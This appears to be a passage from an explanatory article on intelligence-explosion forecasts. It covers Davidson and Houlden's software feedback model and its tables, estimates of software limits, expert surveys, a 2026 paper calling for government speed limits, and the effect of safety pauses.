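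These estimates are based on the assumption that software has recently doubled every three months and has provided half of all AI progress. Software alone would therefore have to double eight times to match a year of overall progress, and 24 times to match three years. In the estimates, automation initially makes software progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days.

With every input at its median, the equations give 24 doublings in 7.3 months. At a constant eight times the old pace, the same doublings would take nine months, so the feedback loop shortens the time by less than two months, and almost all of the speed comes from the initial jump. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay at their medians.

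| Change | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3 months |
| Starting speed-up of 2 instead of 8 | 29 months |
| Starting speed-up of 32 instead of 8 | 1.8 months |
| r starts at 0.8 instead of 1.2 | 27 months |
| r starts at 1.8 instead of 1.2 | 4.1 months |

These times are based on a software limit 88 doublings away, which is eleven years of progress at eight doublings a year. A footnote in the paper instead uses four doublings a year. At that rate, the limit would be 44 doublings away and the first result would rise from 7.3 months to ten.

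The starting speed-up matters a lot and needs better evidence. Five AI researchers' guesses of how much this many artificial researchers would speed up overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. A simple economic calculation gives a 15-fold speed-up in software progress, with a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers and a factor of 5.5 from their thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eight because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. If METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, some of the speed-up is happening before full automation.

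They ran the model many times with values drawn from ranges for all four inputs.

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Growing compute would raise these chances. In one variant, compute grows about 4,000-fold over five years while AI gradually takes over the research. The chance of ten years' progress in one year is then 32%, though part of the increase comes from starting with a higher r and a more distant software limit.

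Davidson and Houlden's model also offers a way to judge *AI 2027*. They estimate that getting from full automation of AI research to a superintelligent AI researcher takes about six years of progress at the recent pace, and they suppose that superintelligence in every field takes another four. *AI 2027*'s 13-month forecast would then require ten years of progress in 13 months. Their model gives a probability of about 20% to progress faster than that, so *AI 2027*'s median is aggressive but well within their range.

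### Why an explosion could fade

Software can't improve forever, because no program running on a pocket calculator could match a human expert. To estimate the limit, Davidson and Houlden began with the efficiency of human learning. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years. If training the first automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP, matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement.

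They then guessed how far software could surpass the brain. People see little data relative to the size of their brains, so more data might make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Studying only relevant material might add a factor of 3 to 10, and better teaching material a factor of 3 to 300. Combining these factors with four other guesses about learning algorithms and teamwork gives a gain of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. They cut the upper figure to 10¹⁰ in case some of the gains overlapped.

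Forethought's paper, after including the uncertain gap between AI and human learning, puts the limit on efficiency 6 to 16 factors of ten away, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. Even the low figure is far beyond any efficiency gain that researchers have measured directly. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Davidson agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, by contrast, doubt that an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

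In the model, progress would slow long before software reached its limit, because r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below one after a sixth of the distance, or about 15 doublings. With the median inputs, the first three years' worth of progress takes 7.3 months, and the next three years' worth takes 19. The steady decline in r is an assumption. Returns could instead collapse early, for example if further gains required enormous experiments, or hold up until software was close to its limit.

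Six years of progress is a millionfold increase in effective compute. Greenblatt roughly estimates that this would produce AI well beyond the best human experts but far short of Chalmers's AI++. With its median inputs, the model therefore reaches clearly superhuman AI in a little over two years, but its equations alone are no reason to expect AI++ soon afterwards.

Training time could slow progress too. In a second variant of the model, each time software progress doubles in speed, developers use one doubling of software to halve the length of their training runs. This hardly changes the results, but the approach works only if runs can keep getting shorter. As with chip manufacturing, a fixed minimum time per generation rules out infinite growth in a finite time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this holds even if each generation brings a bigger improvement than the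 last.

Once software stopped improving, effective compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. With the median inputs, the first tenfold gain would take less than three months. At the recent pace of chip sales, one doubling every nine months, another tenfold gain would take two and a half years. Any further acceleration would have to come from the slower hardware loops that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe.

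### What experts expect

In a small 2025 pilot study, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

These figures are much lower than the 60% in Davidson and Houlden's model, but the model assumes that AI has already automated its own research. The forecasters also had to consider whether that would happen in time. If progress could triple only after full automation, and then had a 60% chance of doing so, the experts' answer would imply about a one-in-three chance of full automation early enough, and the superforecasters' answer about a 13% chance.

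In an earlier survey, from 2022, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers more directly about the gap. It had them suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then estimate the chance that machines would be vastly better at all professions within two years and within 30 years of that point. The median estimates were 10% and 60%. "Vastly better" included vastly cheaper, so falling prices alone could meet the definition. The researchers answered before ChatGPT was released and before AI was doing much AI research.

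Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. All but two said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a severe and urgent risk, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). But saying that something could happen is a weak claim, and 25 interviews can't represent the whole field. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who see unpublished results but also have a stake in their companies' success.

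The same evidence can support either view. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes some observers who see today's coding tools as the start of Good's feedback loop and others who compare them to replacing paper with spreadsheets.

Patel (2026) says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought it could arrive in 2027. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is roughly where Chalmers's AI+ begins.

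### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues carries unusual weight because some of its authors, including Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, help run the companies it discusses. All three signed in a personal capacity. Its case for an explosion is that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced models, and that this workforce would grow as the models improved.

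In *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the Chinese journalist 董 reports the calculation behind the table's 1.5 years. The paper cites central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and returns like these continued, progress could become ten times as fast in about 1.5 years.

The result depends heavily on which end of that range is right. Suppose r stays constant and algorithms initially improve 3.5-fold a year, one recent estimate for language models. Under the simple equation for r, the pace of improvement then increases tenfold in 1.5 years if r is 1.9, but in 4.3 years if r is 1.2. An immediate boost from millions of new researchers would shorten both times, while a falling r would lengthen them and could prevent a tenfold increase altogether.

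The paper presents an intelligence explosion as a possibility to prepare for. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper lists hardware limits, work that resists automation and diminishing returns as things that could slow or prevent one. According to its summary, the feedback loop could overcome the last two, but the evidence for this is preliminary.

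### Deliberate pauses

Most of these models leave out decisions to slow down. Davidson and Houlden explicitly assume that nobody pauses to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. With their median inputs, the first three years' worth of progress would take 7.3 months. A single three-month safety review would extend that to 10.3 months, about 40% longer. The same review would add only 8% to Davidson's three-year takeoff.

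Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the deployment of AI even if self-sustaining acceleration were technically possible. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to prepare such constraints in advance. Their proposals include a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, the ability to shut down high-stakes experiments, and international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind. They also want auditors inside AI companies to track how much research is automated and how fast models are improving, because governments would need that information to enforce a speed limit.
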